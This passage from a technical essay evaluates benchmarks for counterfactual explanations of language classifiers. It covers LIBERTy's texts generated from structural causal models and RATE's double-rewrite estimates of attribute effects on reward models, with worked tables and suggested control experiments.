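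Even with low agreement on single tweets, the two models could share a small, consistent error that the noise hides. Suppose both models make a farmer's tweets more folksy, and a classifier lowers its probability of support by 0.08 when the language is folksy. If real farmers don't write that way, the true effect is zero. But both models' rewrites would give an average effect of −0.08, and the benchmark would count that as correct.

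One published example shows how this might happen. GPT-4 had written a tweet for a teenage girl that began with "OMG" and mentioned her stepmom. When asked to make the girl a farmer, GPT-4 changed "OMG" to "Gosh" and the stepmom to "ma", and placed the scene "out in the fields". Only the last change has much to do with farming. The reference therefore measures the effect of sounding like GPT-4's idea of a farmer, and a ChatGPT rewrite that uses the same stereotype will come closer to that reference than one that merely mentions a farm.

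The benchmark is partly defensible because GPT-4 wrote most of the tweets, so its stereotypes are part of the process that generated them. A faithful counterfactual would then have GPT-4 edit the original tweet for the new profile. In the example, GPT-4 instead edited a tweet it had already edited, and the hashtag it had invented remained.

The risk could be measured by crossing the makers of the models. Let *E*(*A*, *B*) be the error of a rewriter from company *A* against a reference from company *B*. If both companies' models write rewrites and references for the same texts,

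$$\text{family advantage} = \frac{E(A,B) + E(B,A)}{2} - \frac{E(A,A) + E(B,B)}{2}$$

A positive value means that rewriters score better against references from their own model family. Differences in the rewriters' overall skill or the references' difficulty cancel out. The stance benchmark contains only one of the four combinations, with both models from OpenAI. Toker and colleagues later avoided this overlap by having Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite texts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated. This removes the same-family advantage, but not the effect of any tendencies that the two companies' models share.

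## Texts generated from a known causal model: the LIBERTy benchmark

An edited text reflects the habits of its editor, whether a crowd worker or GPT-4. Toker and colleagues produced the reference texts for the LIBERTy benchmark without editing. They wrote the rules of a small artificial world and had a language model turn its facts into prose. To make a counterfactual, they changed one fact and ran the process again. They released the benchmark in January 2026 and published it in July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Matching outperformed model rewrites on LIBERTy, the reverse of their ranking on CEBaB.

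### From equations to a pair of texts

Each dataset starts from a structural causal model, a list of concepts with an equation for each. The equation computes the concept's value from other concepts and a random number, its noise. In the dataset on CV screening, race, gender and age group are random draws, and education depends on all three:

$$\text{education} = \text{round}\big(0.4\,(\text{race}+\text{age}+\text{gender}) + \text{noise}\big)$$

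Education levels run from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and results outside this range are set to the nearest level. Similar equations produce socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering, certificates and finally the candidate's quality, the label that classifiers have to predict.

One published example is a 41-year-old Black woman with a high school education, low socioeconomic status and nine years of work experience. GPT-4o writes her personal statement from these concept values, a persona and a template. The persona adds details unrelated to the concepts, such as her job in online advertising and the time she paused a family dinner to explain a new testing strategy. The template sets the order of topics. Gemini derived 1,235 templates from 342 real personal statements. GPT-4o doesn't receive the causal graph or the equations.

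GPT-4o writes at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. With random sampling, each text would depend on hundreds of unrecorded random choices, and the second text would differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the concept. But temperature zero alone gives generic, repetitive texts, so the persona and template add variety that researchers can record and reuse.

To generate a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues follow a procedure from Pearl. They keep the noise, persona and template the same, set the chosen concept to its new value, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. In the published example, they raised the candidate's socioeconomic status from low to medium. Only volunteering depends directly on this status, and the increase was too small to make her a volunteer, so no other concept changed.

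Changing her gender would have had wider consequences. The next table shows the equations worked out with invented noise values. Her race is coded as 0 and her age group as 1, and her gender changes from 0 to 1.

| Concept | Formula before rounding | Noise | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 (race + age + gender) + noise | 0.00 | 0.40, high school | 0.80, bachelor's |
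| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 education + 0.25 age + noise | 0.10 | 0.35, low | 0.80, medium |
| Work experience | 0.5 age + 0.3 education + noise | 0.10 | 0.60, 6–10 years | 0.90, 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2 education + 0.3 status + noise | −0.35 | −0.35, no | 0.15, no |
| Certificates | 0.15 (education + experience) + noise | 0.10 | 0.25, no | 0.40, no |
| Quality | 0.3 (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0.10 | 0.40, not recommended | 0.70, potential hire |

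The man gets a better label although gender doesn't appear in the formula for quality. GPT-4o would then write a statement for a man with a bachelor's degree and medium socioeconomic status.

### Three datasets and five explained models

| Dataset | Text | Concepts | Label | Test pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | 7, such as gender, department and seniority | None, verbal or physical | 1,317 | 351 |
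| Disease detection | Post in a medical forum | 7 symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | 8, such as race, education and certificates | Three levels of quality | 998 | 313 |

Each original test text has about three counterfactuals, one for each of three randomly chosen concept changes. Each dataset also has about 1,500 texts for the explained models and 500 for the explanation methods, none of them counterfactuals. In the disease data, the causal arrows are reversed and run from the label to the concepts, because a disease causes its symptoms.

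Toker and colleagues trained three of the explained models on these texts: DeBERTa-v3, T5 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. These models' accuracy on the three-way labels ranged from 49% to 74%. They only prompted the other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was thus classifying texts that it had also generated.

Thirteen graduates rated samples of 349 single texts and 312 pairs. On scales from 1 to 5, the texts averaged 4.79 for coherence and 4.85 for fluency. The annotators found 94.2% of the concept values in the texts, either stated or easy to infer. The figure was 100% for disease detection but only 84.7% for CV screening. The researchers think the lower figure is probably due to GPT-4o filtering socially sensitive details.

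For each pair, the annotators rated how likely it was that the same person had written both texts in parallel worlds that differed in the concept. The average rating was 4.44. Toker and colleagues conclude from the validation that people see the pairs as realistic variants that differ in only one concept. But two texts can plausibly come from the same person and still differ in several other ways, which the annotators did not rate.

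### Matching overtakes rewriting

Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote the test texts, using a prompt that specified which concepts to keep and which might have to change. The competing methods searched for similar texts that already had the desired concept value and averaged the explained model's output over the three closest matches. Two of these methods measured similarity by comparing the texts' concept values, as predicted by a classifier. The other three compared the vectors that a neural network computed for the texts, and the most successful of the three used a DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned to predict the dataset's label.

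In each cell of the table, the first number is the estimation error, averaged over the same three distances as on CEBaB (lower is better). The second is order-faithfulness (higher is better).

| Method | CV | Disease | Violence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.67, 0.36 | 0.47, 0.58 | 0.55, 0.49 |
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the label | 0.35, 0.72 | 0.36, 0.75 | 0.32, 0.76 | 0.34, 0.74 |
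| Matching, concept probabilities | 0.47, 0.66 | 0.44, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.73 | 0.44, 0.69 |
| Matching, most likely concept values | 0.46, 0.66 | 0.48, 0.69 | 0.41, 0.71 | 0.45, 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.50, 0.62 | 0.46, 0.69 | 0.51, 0.63 | 0.49, 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.50, 0.63 | 0.52, 0.65 | 0.51, 0.64 | 0.51, 0.64 |

Most of the reversal comes from worse rewriting rather than better matching. The rewriter's error rose from 0.32 for zero-shot ChatGPT on CEBaB to 0.55 for Gemini here, while the error from matching on predicted concept values fell only slightly, from 0.49 with ten matches to 0.45 with three. The explained models also differ, so this comparison is only rough.

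Rewriting sometimes had a lower error than matching. When the explained model was GPT-4o and the texts were personal statements, rewriting had an error of 0.43, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for the matching methods. On the nurse interviews, it also had a lower error than the two matching methods whose encoders were not fine-tuned on the label.

The best matching method had an error of only 0.11 for DeBERTa on the nurse interviews, which is hard to explain. Training an encoder to predict a label tends to place texts with the same predicted label close together. The nearest text with a new concept value should then often get much the same prediction as the original, which would pull the estimated effect towards zero. Gat and colleagues got a similar error, 0.09, only when they added the reference texts themselves to the pool of candidates.

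Toker and colleagues credit the encoder's task-specific representations for the method's performance, and they keep counterfactuals out of the data for the explanation methods. The encoder's similarity to the explained model may also help. The method's average error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, which is the same type of network as the encoder and was trained for the same task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. An independent rerun would be worthwhile, but the reversal doesn't depend on this one method, since every other form of matching also beat rewriting on average.

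Rewriting still did worse than the best matching method when effects were averaged over texts. Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts by average effect size and counted how many pairs of concepts each method put in the right order. Rewriting got 61% right and the best matching method 85%. On the nurse interviews, rewriting got 77%, close to the 78% for matching on the most likely concept values. On the disease posts it got 48%, no better than a random ranking.

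### The chance level of order-faithfulness

An order-faithfulness of 0.49 looks like guessing, but the chance level depends on ties. Take one text *x*, one class and two concept changes, with rewrites $\tilde{x}_1$ and $\tilde{x}_2$. The output on the original drops out when we compare the two estimated effects:

$$\big[f(\tilde{x}_1)-f(x)\big]-\big[f(\tilde{x}_2)-f(x)\big] = f(\tilde{x}_1)-f(\tilde{x}_2)$$

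The measure therefore checks whether the explained model's outputs put the two rewrites in the same order as the two reference texts. If outputs never tie, a random guess is right half the time. Now suppose the reference outputs tie with probability $t_r$ and the explanation's with probability $t_e$, independently of each other. If two ties count as agreement and a tie on one side only counts as disagreement, then

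$$\text{chance level} = t_r\,t_e + \frac{(1-t_r)(1-t_e)}{2}$$

The chance level is 0.40 if the explanation ties in 20% of cases and the reference never ties. It is 0.33 if each ties in a third of cases and 0.66 if each ties in 80%. An explanation that always reports no effect scores $t_r$, which is close to zero for a classifier with continuous probabilities.

The three trained models output continuous probabilities, so ties should be rare and the chance level close to 0.5. For these models, rewriting averaged 0.67 on the nurse interviews, 0.54 on the personal statements and 0.47 on the disease posts. Rewriting therefore ordered the effects clearly better than chance on the interviews, slightly better on the personal statements and no better on the disease posts.

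The overall figure of 0.49 is lower than these results suggest because rewriting averaged only 0.38 for Llama and GPT-4o. It scored 0.10 for Llama on the disease posts. Without ties, that score would mean rewriting got nine comparisons out of ten backwards, which is hard to do even with very poor edits. More likely, many of the rewrites' outputs tied, or the scoring treated missing rewrites as zero effects. If the reference never tied and 80% of the rewrites' comparisons did, guessing on the rest would score 0.10. Toker and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred. Ties should be rarer for matching, which averages three outputs, so the fairer comparison is on the trained models, where the best matching method averaged 0.81 and rewriting 0.56.

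### Do human references reward imitation?

Toker and colleagues think the reversal occurs because scoring against human edits rewards imitating them. On LIBERTy, resembling a human edit doesn't help, because the same process generates the original and the reference. They argue that matching does better there because its candidates also come from that process.

This explanation predicts the reversal, but the reversal doesn't test it, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. CEBaB has short reviews with four aspects that don't influence each other, while LIBERTy has texts of over 300 words with seven or eight concepts, many of them linked. The benchmarks also use different rewriters.

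To test the imitation claim directly, people could edit a few hundred LIBERTy texts using the same instructions as Gemini. If Gemini's rewrites scored well against these human edits but badly against the regenerated texts, that would be good evidence for the claim. If they scored badly against both, they would be poor edits, and imitation would not explain their low scores.

### Changes passed on through mediators

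LIBERTy's reference values measure the total effect of a concept, because changing the concept also changes all its consequences. A narrow edit, which changes little besides the concept itself, comes closer to measuring the direct effect.

In one published pair, the original text is an interview with James, a psychiatric nurse. Toker and colleagues changed his gender to female, which, under the causal model's equations, also moved the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care. In the equation for violence, gender and department each contribute 0.5 per step. Before rounding, the change lowers the violence score by 1.0, half directly through gender and half through the department. An editor who changed only the nurse's gender would miss the effect through the department.

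The total effect can also make a model look sensitive to a concept that it ignores. Toker and colleagues measure sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. On the interviews, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.72 to race, higher than the effect of race on the true label (0.48). This seems to conflict with their conclusion that models like GPT-4o respond little to demographic concepts, which they attribute to safety training. But race influences the department in the equations, so GPT-4o may have reacted to the new department and not to race. It responded to the department more strongly than to any other concept (1.20).

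If this difference between total and direct effects caused the reversal, the gap between rewriting and matching should be smallest in the disease data, where few concepts affect others. Light sensitivity and nasal congestion can make a headache worse, but the other five symptoms influence no other concept, so their total and direct effects are the same. Yet rewriting did worst on this dataset, where its error exceeded that of the best matching method by 0.31, compared with 0.15 for the interviews and 0.17 for the personal statements.

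The matching methods based on concept values also aim at a direct effect, because they look for texts in which all the other concepts, including mediators, stay the same. Any disadvantage from holding the mediators fixed should therefore affect them too, but they beat rewriting on all three datasets.

Toker and colleagues also tried four rewriting prompts, using the personal statements and the three trained models. The table's descriptions follow the published wording of the prompts.

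| Prompt | What Gemini may change besides the concept | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only change | Nothing | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix confounders | Anything except the listed confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and confounders | Listed mediators, where consistency requires it | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Fix all | Any causally linked concept, where consistency requires it | 0.54 | 0.58 |

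The strictest prompt did worst, as one would expect if the reference measures total effects. The prompt called "fix all" did best, but this result is difficult to interpret. Toker and colleagues describe the prompt as an instruction to hold all other concepts fixed, while its published wording allows adjustments. If Gemini received the instruction they describe, holding the mediators fixed worked best, which would count against the total-effects explanation. They also write that the prompt naming mediators and confounders did best, and they used it for all the other experiments, but it ranks third of four on both measures in their own results.

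Either way, the choice of prompt matters less than the choice between rewriting and matching. For the same data and models, the best matching method had an error of 0.28 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79. Switching from the worst prompt to the best closes about a sixth of the gap in error between rewriting and matching, and less than a third of the gap in order-faithfulness.

None of the prompts gave Gemini the equations. Without them, it could take into account that education depends on gender, but it couldn't determine that a particular candidate would have had a bachelor's degree as a man. The matching methods didn't have the equations either, but they had 500 texts generated with those equations, while Gemini had no examples. One could test whether the problem is missing information or poor editing by including every new concept value in the prompt, for example "male, bachelor's degree,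 medium socioeconomic status". If rewriting still did worse than matching, the problem would be the wording of the edits.

### Texts from the same source as the reference

GPT-4o wrote both the reference and the matched texts from the same kinds of template and persona. A rewrite is a GPT-4o text that Gemini has edited. This difference could matter a great deal if GPT-4o has standard ways of expressing a concept.

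The disease data give a reason to suspect this. Both posts in a published pair describe the fever as "intense feverishness" and the headache as "a gentle but persistent discomfort". GPT-4o's prompt lists the symptoms in words, so these phrases may come from a fixed set. If so, a matched post about a strong fever would probably contain the same phrase, while Gemini would have to write its own. GPT-4o's list also leaves out absent symptoms, and the post doesn't mention them. An editor removing a fever might instead write that the patient has none, and a classifier could still respond to the word "fever".

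Classifiers trained on these posts could easily learn to rely on such phrases. But that can't be the whole explanation. Llama and GPT-4o had no such training, and rewriting had even larger errors for them on the disease posts (0.78 and 0.79) than for the trained models (0.54 to 0.63).

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests whether language models' explanations of their answers help predict their behaviour, also warns that unconstrained edits by models can drift away from natural data. It reports that an earlier editing method produced medically inconsistent cases from breast cancer data. It therefore takes its counterfactuals from existing data, as in matching.

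The results of Toker and colleagues can't show how much a shared source helps, because every matched text came from GPT-4o and every rewrite from Gemini. Using GPT-4o for the rewrites as well would test whether the editor's style matters. A third model could also write the pool of candidates. If matching then lost much of its lead, that would mean the lead came from the shared source, and matching would probably do less well on ordinary collections of texts by many authors.

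### What else changes when GPT-4o writes again

At temperature zero, the same prompt always gives the same text, but a small change to the prompt can still change much of the text, because once one word differs, every later word can differ too. In the advertising specialist's second statement, where only her socioeconomic status should have changed, she also mentions opportunities to lead teams, which she doesn't in the first. A classifier that rewards leadership would give the second statement a higher score, and the reference would count the increase as an effect of socioeconomic status.

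In the disease pair, the change was to remove a slight weakness. The new post no longer mentions fatigue, but it adds that the patient has trouble keeping up with a niece and nephew's energy, which again suggests weakness.

These are still correct counterfactuals by the formal definition, because GPT-4o is part of the process and Toker and colleagues fixed all the other inputs. They call the pairs "gold" with respect to that process but prefer the word "silver" because both the process and the texts are artificial. The reference therefore measures the effect of changing a value in GPT-4o's prompt, including any other changes GPT-4o makes to the text as a result. This is not quite the same as the effect of socioeconomic status itself on the classifier's output.

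Llama's results on the interviews suggest how large these extra differences can be. Its sensitivity was nearly the same for all seven concepts, between 0.21 and 0.23, although the department's true effect is more than twice that of race. Llama may have responded mainly to GPT-4o's rewriting of the interview, regardless of which concept had changed. If so, the order of its reference effects is mostly noise, and no method should do much better than chance. The matching methods indeed scored only 0.50 to 0.56 for order-faithfulness.

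Random differences of this kind don't explain the reversal, because they add noise to the reference for every method. A consistent difference could favour matching if it also appears in the matched texts. Suppose GPT-4o always gives higher-status candidates more leadership experience. Matched statements by such candidates would also include more of it, but a narrow edit would not add that experience.

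A control experiment could measure the noise directly. GPT-4o would generate each text again from a prompt that is worded or arranged differently but keeps every concept value the same, for example by listing the values in another order. The average change in the explained model's output would show how much regeneration alone contributes to the reference effects.

### Synthetic text and later use

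Toker and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may express concepts differently from people, but answer that language models write a growing share of real text, so many future classifiers will process such text anyway. They also argue that the causal model does not have to match the real world. The benchmark tests whether an explanation captures how the explained model behaves, and a model can respond to a concept whether or not the equations behind the text are realistic.

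The second argument is sound for the effects themselves but weaker for the ranking of explanation methods, which may depend on the kind of text. Matching, for example, needs a pool that contains close counterparts, and these are easier to find among texts generated from reused templates and personas than among real personal statements. The first argument is strongest for texts that language models usually write, such as chatbot answers.

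In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) later used the disease texts for another purpose, to try to draw a causal graph of how a language model reaches its answers. The model being explained proposes the concepts, labels the texts and writes chains of counterfactuals. It keeps a rewrite only if it judges that the target concept changed as intended and that at most one or two others changed. If a rewrite fails, the model gets up to five more attempts. The concepts the models proposed for the disease texts matched the symptoms in the LIBERTy equations.

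Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on LIBERTy, say the model's dependence on its own judgments is a limitation and suggest checking those judgments through human audits or agreement among several models. They evaluated their graphs by measuring how well a concept's direct causes predict it, without using LIBERTy's counterfactual pairs. Those pairs could also be used to test whether the rewrites the filter accepts are closer to the regenerated texts than the ones it rejects.

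## Rewrites applied to reward models: RATE and its tests with known answers

*RATE*, which Reber and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, rewrites chatbot answers, forum posts and film reviews. The researchers had no human edits or regenerated texts to score these rewrites against. They assumed that the rewrites would contain unwanted changes and looked for a way to make those changes cancel out. Their main tests use attributes that should have no effect on the reward.

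RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) estimates how much an attribute such as length, positive sentiment or helpfulness affects the reward on average. The attribute must be binary, so a researcher has to divide a measure like length into "long" and "short".

### Why one rewrite misleads

In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a text that has the attribute also has typos, and its reward is −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to remove the attribute but also corrects the typos, and the new text gets −5.6. The difference is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the attribute appears to lower the reward by two points.

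GPT-4o then rewrites its own rewrite to put the attribute back. The result has the attribute and clean spelling, and it also scores −5.6. The difference between the two clean texts is 0, so the spelling had affected the reward model's score and the attribute had not.

RATE makes this second comparison for every text. Let *x* be an original that has the attribute, *x′* the rewrite without it and *x″* the rewrite of that rewrite. The two estimates of the attribute's effect are

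$$\text{one rewrite: } f(x)-f(x'), \qquad \text{RATE: } f(x'')-f(x')$$

For an original without the attribute, they are *f(x′)* − *f(x)* and *f(x′)* − *f(x″)*. RATE averages the effects within each of the two groups, then combines the averages, weighted by group size. It does not use the original's own reward. The extra rewrite is cheap, since both rounds together cost about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

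The same subtraction can also remove the effect of larger unintended changes than corrected typos. In one published example, a chatbot had asked a user what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o was told to make this reply positive, but it also added an explanation of the service, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When GPT-4o then made the text negative, it kept the explanation, and the reward fell only to 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.031 for positive sentiment, which includes the benefit of the added explanation. RATE compares the two rewrites, which both contain the explanation, and gives an effect of 0.014.

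Reber and colleagues also compared the rewards of originals with those of second rewrites, which should have the same attribute values as the originals. The two distributions would have matched if GPT-4o had changed only sentiment, but they differed for a set of chatbot dialogues.

### When the errors cancel

RATE gives the right average effect if two assumptions hold. The first is that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may fix typos in some texts and miss them in others, but it must fix them equally often when making a text positive and when making one negative.

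The second assumption is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the reward whatever the rest of the text is like. Write *w* for the attribute, *z* for everything the rewriter leaves alone and *ξ* for everything it might change by accident. The reward must then have the form

$$f(x) = g(w,z) + h(\xi)$$

If the first assumption fails, RATE has an error of its own. Let $b_1$ be the average value of *h* after a rewrite that adds the attribute, and $b_0$ its average after one that removes it. With a true effect of *τ*, the expected estimate is

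$$\mathbb{E}[\text{RATE}] = \tau + b_1 - b_0$$

Typo correction contributes equally to $b_1$ and $b_0$, so it cancels out. But if a rewriter adds bullet points that raise the reward by 0.3 when it lengthens an answer and by only 0.1 when it shortens one, RATE would overstate the effect of length by 0.2, however many answers the researcher used.

If the second assumption fails, RATE measures a different effect. Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 to a long messy answer and 2.0 to a short messy one, but 5.0 and 3.0 to clean versions of the same answers. Length adds 1.0 to the score in messy text and 2.0 in clean text. RATE's estimate is 2.0, because both texts it compares are clean. Comparing the original long messy answer with its short, clean rewrite would give 3.0 − 3.0 = 0.

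The figure of 2.0 is wrong for the original answers, but it measures the effect of length in text written the way GPT-4o writes. That may even be the more useful number for someone who wants to know how a reward model will shape a chatbot whose answers are already clean.

Reber and colleagues also assume, without stating it as a condition, that every rewrite has the requested attribute value. This is part of their definition of a rewrite, so their theory does not cover rewrites that miss their target. They call the two stated assumptions "merely sufficient" and say the theorem is meant to show that the approach is "not vacuous", so the case for RATE depends on its experiments.

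### First letters and planted typos

A reward model's score should not depend on whether a film review starts with a vowel. Reber and colleagues used this attribute to test RATE on IMDB reviews with planted typos. In the published examples, scrambled words such as "aer" and "yoru" appear only in reviews that start with a vowel, so the attribute is correlated with bad spelling.

Adding typos to only one group makes the test harder for a single rewrite, because if two groups of equal size had equally many typos, the effects of correcting them would cancel out in the overall average.

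The naive comparison of averages and the single rewrite both indicated an effect that does not exist, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. The next table shows the three published examples that start with a vowel, with rewards from the reward model ArmoRM.

| Original begins | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
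| "In the tilte I write" | 0.0516 | 0.0520 | 0.0524 | −0.0003 | +0.0004 |
| "Up until the last 20 minutes, I aws" | 0.0789 | 0.1091 | 0.1100 | −0.0302 | +0.0009 |
| "Imagine that you aer asked" | 0.0642 | 0.0961 | 0.0950 | −0.0319 | −0.0011 |

The average effect is −0.0208 with one rewrite and +0.0001 with RATE. The ten published originals in this test all have rewards between 0.05 and 0.10, so an error of 0.02 is large.

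### Length and a sentiment classifier

The other test replaces the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. Reber and colleagues assume that length has almost no effect on its output, because an accurate classifier should not classify a review as positive because it is long.

They then correlated length with sentiment. From a larger pool of IMDB reviews, they drew eleven datasets of 9,148 reviews each. In every dataset, half of the reviews were positive and half were long. The share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% in the first dataset to 100% in the last, in steps of five points, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. A perfect classifier that outputs 1 for positive and 0 for negative ignores length, but its naive length effect would rise from 0 to 1 across the datasets. Colour seemed to matter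 in a similar way in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with bars. The naive estimate did become large in the experiment, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero and was steadier than the estimate from a single rewrite.

The assumed answer is plausible, but the classifier's accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it. A longer review contains more evidence, so it might make the classifier more confident, raising the scores of positive reviews and lowering those of negative ones. With equal numbers of each, the average effect would still be about zero, even though length affected every review's score.

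In a third experiment, Reber and colleagues estimated how much helpfulness raises ArmoRM's reward, an effect that should be positive but whose size is unknown. They used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity. They made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex, which should not change the true effect. The naive estimate grew with this correlation, while both rewrite-based estimates stayed nearly constant.

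A constant estimate says less about accuracy than it seems to. The datasets mix the same four kinds of response in different proportions. Let *A* be the average measured effect in responses that are helpful and complex or unhelpful and simple, and *B* the average in the other two kinds. With *p* as the share of helpful responses that are complex, the estimate is

$$pA + (1-p)B$$

The estimate stays constant whenever *A* and *B* are equal. A rewriting error that adds 0.1 everywhere, or one that halves every effect, leaves them equal, so a constant estimate can still be wrong. One rewrite and two rewrites both gave steady estimates, but Reber and colleagues also report that the two methods differ significantly on the size of effects, including the effect of helpfulness, so at least one of them must be wrong.

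### What deployed reward models do with length

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three open reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. They reported effects in standard deviations so they could compare models with different scales.

For FsfairX, the naive comparison gave a larger length bias than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that earlier reports may have exaggerated this bias because long answers in the test data were also better in other ways. The company NCSOFT designed a second model, OffsetBias, to correct several biases in FsfairX, including its preference for length. RATE showed that OffsetBias no longer had the length bias but now penalised complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

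The comparison of FsfairX and OffsetBias is modest evidence that RATE can detect a real effect, since there was reason to expect a smaller length bias in OffsetBias. But it tests only the direction of the difference, because nobody knew in advance how much smaller the bias should be.

Eight published rewrites of answers from the forum ELI5 show how much a second rewrite can change the estimated effect of length. With ArmoRM's rewards, the average estimate is 0.019 from one rewrite and 0.002 from two. One original begins "it evolved from the very first first person shooters. back then", with a missing capital in each sentence. GPT-4o made it longer and tidier, which raised the reward by 0.038. Shortening it again lowered the reward by only 0.007.

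Eight answers are too few to settle the question of ArmoRM's length bias, and another example shows a problem that more answers would not fix. GPT-4o expanded an explanation of why people shake their limbs after stretching from about 70 words to nearly 120, then cut the result to under 60. The rewards for the three versions, in order, were 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a length effect of +0.013, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives -0.011. But RATE compared a bigger difference in length, and the second rewrite also dropped a link. "Longer" doesn't specify an amount, so the measured effect depends on how much the rewriter changes the length, and two careful audits with different rewriters could report different effects and both be correct.

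These reward models date from 2024, and newer ones can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is verbose. All five models failed this test. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the verbose version, while several newer ones penalised it, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers.

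Fein and colleagues used a single rewrite to make the answers verbose. The risk of unintended changes is smaller than with RATE's forum posts because Llama 3.1 8B wrote both the originals and the rewrites, so there were fewer human typos and missing capitals to correct. Shortening the verbose answers again would show whether the rewriting itself contributed to the penalty.

### What a test with a zero answer misses

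In epidemiology, a negative control is an effect that should be zero. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) compared treatments for depression using insurance records. One of its 52 negative controls was ingrown nails, which no antidepressant causes. If one drug appears to lead to more ingrown nails than another, something is wrong with the method. RATE's first-letter test works the same way, and it exposed a problem with using a single rewrite.

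A negative control can detect bias only from errors that it shares with the effect of interest (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026, *Negative controls and how to use them*). RATE's two controls meet this condition only partly. Changing a review's first letter usually takes a small edit, so that test shows that typo correction cancels out but reveals little about the heavy rewriting needed to make an answer unhelpful. The DistilBERT test uses length rewrites, but a reward model may respond to the formatting and extra detail that come with a longer answer, which a sentiment classifier may ignore.

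Even a perfectly matched negative control can't detect a rewriter that does nothing, because two identical texts always get the same reward. The first-letter examples show that this is a practical concern. GPT-4o was supposed to make "Up until the last 20 minutes" start with a consonant but produced "Until the last 20 minutes". It also changed "In the tilte" to "In the title". Among the seven reviews that started with a consonant, one got its vowel in the first rewrite and kept it in the second. So in three of the ten examples, RATE compared two texts that both start with a vowel. The estimated effect for these is close to zero, as it should be, but it would have been close to zero even if the reward depended strongly on whether a text starts with a vowel.

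Schuemie and colleagues therefore argue that a proper test also needs positive controls, real effects of known size. Good positive controls are hard to find in medicine, so the researchers made their own by adding simulated cases to the negative controls until one treatment carried 1.5, 2 or 4 times the risk of the other. They also allowed a method's error to change with the size of the true effect, which they could not have detected with negative controls alone.

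For reward models, a positive control would be simple to make. A researcher could add a bonus *β* to the reward of every text that starts with a vowel:

$$f_\beta(x) = f(x) + \beta\,w(x)$$

where *w(x)* is 1 if the text starts with a vowel and 0 otherwise. The true effect rises by exactly *β*, so RATE's estimate should rise by *β* as well. In the ten published examples, it would rise by only 0.7*β*, because three comparisons contain two texts that both start with a vowel. Ten examples cannot establish the failure rate for the whole experiment, but the calculation would need no new rewrites or rewards. It would measure missed targets only, since the bonus doesn't respond to off-target changes, so it would complement the existing test.

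### What human edits can and cannot add

A reference like CEBaB tests whether a method gets the size of nonzero effects right, which negative controls do not measure. The edits by Abraham and colleagues' workers produced large effects, such as the 1.84-star difference between bad and good food, so a method that halves every effect would score badly. However, human edits cannot establish that a concept's effect is zero, because an editor's habits can change the explained model's output even when the concept has no effect.

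An invented example shows how the two kinds of test complement each other. A classifier ignores one attribute and responds to another with an effect of 0.50. The human editors tend to exaggerate when they change the second attribute, which raises its measured effect to 0.60.

| Method | Estimate where the truth is 0 | Estimate where the truth is 0.50 | Error against the human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
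| Accurate | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Halves every effect | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Always reports zero | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Adds 0.10 to every effect | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Only the last method fails the test whose correct answer is zero. Comparison with the human edits reveals the flaws in the second and third methods but ranks the last one first. Running RATE on CEBaB's reviews would combine the two kinds of evidence. RATE would have to be scored on average effects, because it is designed to estimate averages and can be far off for a single text.

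### Helpfulness and the limits of inspection

RATE's estimates are least convincing for helpfulness. One HelpSteer response, which says that a conversation is about treatment options for anxiety, specifically medication, gets a reward of 0.164. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which gets 0.047. When GPT-4o tried to make that version helpful again, the original information was gone, so it wrote a request for more details about the pills, which gets 0.040. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of helpfulness of 0.117, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gets −0.007.

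Here the second rewrite cancels the effect it should measure, because the lost information was what made the response helpful. The problem affects only one direction, since GPT-4o can add information to an unhelpful response and then remove it.

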